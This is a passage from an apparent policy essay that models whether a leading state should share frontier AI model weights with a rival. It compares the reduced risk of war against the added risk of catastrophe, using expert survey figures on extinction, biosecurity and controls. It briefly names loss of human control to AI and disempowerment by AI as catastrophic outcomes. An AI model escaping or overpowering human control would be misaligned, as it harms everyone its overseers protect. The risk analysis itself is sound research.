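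For the same reason, a short lead does not by itself justify sharing. In the original example, if the rival is only two months behind and *W* stays at 2%, the gain from sharing equals the added risk. But a rival that close has less reason to fear being overpowered, so *W* may be lower. If it falls in proportion to the lead, to 0.5%, the gain is about 0.13 points against an added risk of 0.5 points, and the risk exceeds the gain by the same ratio as before. With a two-year lead, the added risk rises to 6 points, so *W* would have to reach 24% to justify sharing.

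*Against racing to AGI* suggests that the effective lead may be very short whatever the leader does. If a well-resourced state can steal a model's weights, and has the skill to use and improve them, it can always catch up. Sharing would then give away little that the rival could not take. But a rival confident it could steal the next model would also need little reassurance, unless it feared the leader was about to improve its security.

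### Accidents in the race

Sharing can also change how carefully both states develop AI, so the calculation needs a term for the change in the chance of a racing accident. This term covers only the effect of a faster or slower race, because *h* already includes the rival's accidents with the shared model. As in the race models, the change can be positive or negative.

In the original example, sharing adds 1.5 percentage points more risk than it removes. If the chance of a racing accident without sharing were 10%, sharing would have to cut it to 8.5% to break even. If sharing raised it to 11.5%, the net increase in risk would double to 3 points. A modest effect on caution could therefore matter more than the entire effect on the chance of war.

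In the 2026 forecasts, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress, partly because rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. If the difference is due to the pace itself, sharing would have to move the world more than a third of the way from rapid to slow progress to make up the 1.5 points. A transfer that only calmed the rival probably wouldn't do that, but one made as part of an agreement to slow down might.

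*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes a similar comparison in words instead of numbers. It rates the risk of war as high and the risk of misuse as low if the US government races ahead with its own project. It rates the risk of war as medium and the risk of misuse as high if AI development stays largely private and capable models are openly released. It rates the risk of loss of control as high in both cases, so on this view, spreading AI to reduce the fear of war would leave one of the gravest dangers in place.

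### What controls have to achieve

Controlled deployment reduces both the catastrophic risk that sharing adds and the reassurance it brings. Suppose controls halve the gain from reassurance in the original example to 0.25 points. If they cut the added risk to a third, it falls to 0.67 points, which still exceeds the gain. If they cut it to a tenth, it falls to 0.2 points, slightly less than the gain. To break even, the controls have to cut the added risk by a factor of eight, or by a factor of twenty if they leave only a fifth of the original gain.

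A tenfold reduction may be possible. In the biosecurity survey, experts imagined that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models' weights closed and protected the models against misuse, and if firms that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. Those measures removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. However, DNA screening is a safeguard outside the model, and a government with its own laboratories could avoid it.

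The experts surveyed by MIT expected less from ordinary precautions. Of 24 AI risks, they gave 18 a more than 10% chance of catastrophe. They thought cost-effective measures would reduce that number to 5 but leave all 24 above 5%. For a model inside a rival's data centre, a tenfold reduction in risk would probably require hardware that is years away.

### When some catastrophes are worse than others

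So far the calculation has treated every catastrophe as equally bad. But extinction would kill ten times as many people as a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity, and it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis of an AI race that ignores the loss of human control "drastically incomplete."

A leader can adjust for this by giving extinction a larger weight. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of their figure for AI catastrophe in general. Superforecasters' figures implied a share of a little under a fifth. If a quarter of the catastrophes counted in *h* would end in extinction, and extinction is ten times as bad as a great war, the average AI catastrophe is as bad as 3.25 great wars. The harm from sharing in the original example then rises from 2 points to 6.5, and the break-even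 value of *h* falls from 0.75% to about 0.23%. If extinction is a hundred times as bad, the break-even value is about 0.03%.

These figures assume that the war would never cause extinction. If wars and AI catastrophes were equally likely to end humanity, the weights would raise both sides by the same proportion and leave the comparison unchanged. The weighting therefore counts against sharing only to the extent that an AI catastrophe is more likely than a war to cause extinction.

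Governments may use different weights. In Aarne and Petrie's model, decisive defeat by a rival is as bad as nuclear war or disempowerment by AI. They say this is probably unrealistic, because states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that a more realistic weighting could make racing more tempting. The weight on defeat also matters for sharing, because a leader that regards defeat as a catastrophe has to count the chance that its rival would use the shared model to win as part of the risk. A reader concerned only with mass death or extinction would give that chance less weight.

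### The value of waiting

The formula also leaves out the value of waiting. The leader cannot recall shared weights, so it may do better to learn how careful its rival is before sharing them.

Suppose the leader thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful, with an *h* of 0.15%, or careless, with an *h* of 1.2%. Giving away eight months then adds either 0.1 or 0.8 points of risk, an average of 0.45. Since the gain is 0.5 points, sharing immediately has an average net gain of 0.05 points. But if the leader could first find out which kind of rival it faces, it would share only with the careful one, for a net gain of 0.4 points. Since the rival has an even chance of being careful, waiting is worth 0.2 points on average, four times as much as sharing immediately.

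War may break out during the wait, but in this example waiting is still better unless the delay would lose more than 60% of the gain. It could lose that much if the danger of war is concentrated in a short period, such as the months when a rival can see that the leader's AI is improving itself. Waiting also doesn't help if the leader learns nothing from it, which might happen if the rival behaves carefully only until it has the weights. Incident reports, joint testing and monitored network access would make waiting more useful, because they could reveal that a rival is careless and the leader could then stop them.

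*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies related reasoning to the decision to deploy AI. In its model, the chance that a system is safe rises towards certainty the longer its developer works on safety, but a developer that waits may lose the race. The model draws on real options theory, a way of valuing the right to delay an investment. However, it sets the thresholds for deployment by comparing fixed payoffs, so it does not show how much a leader should give up to resolve its uncertainty about a rival.

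### The leader's response and third parties

The formula assumes that the leader carries on as before, but a leader that has given up its advantage might hurry to regain it. Suppose its own development carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and rushing doubles that for two years. This adds 2 percentage points, as much as the rival's possession of the model adds in the original example. If the leader succeeded, it would also reopen the gap and revive the rival's fear, so it would lose the gain from sharing after adding both risks.

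Other countries and private groups could also change the result. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models what might happen if AI helped many more science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. In this scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If a shared AI model leaked and gave the public this ability eight months early, the leak would add almost 0.6 percentage points of risk, slightly more than the original gain from preventing war. Comparing the two risks this way overstates the harm from a leak, because the figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far fewer than in a large nuclear war. It also assumes that the leak is certain, and with a one-in-ten chance of a leak, the added risk is below 0.06 points.

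American allies might ask for whatever China received. If three more governments got the model eight months early and each ran a 1% yearly risk, they would together add another 2 percentage points of risk. *W* also leaves out wars that China might fight with other countries. A China that felt secure against the United States might be more willing to use force against a weaker country, so its neighbours could face more danger even if war between the United States and China became less likely.
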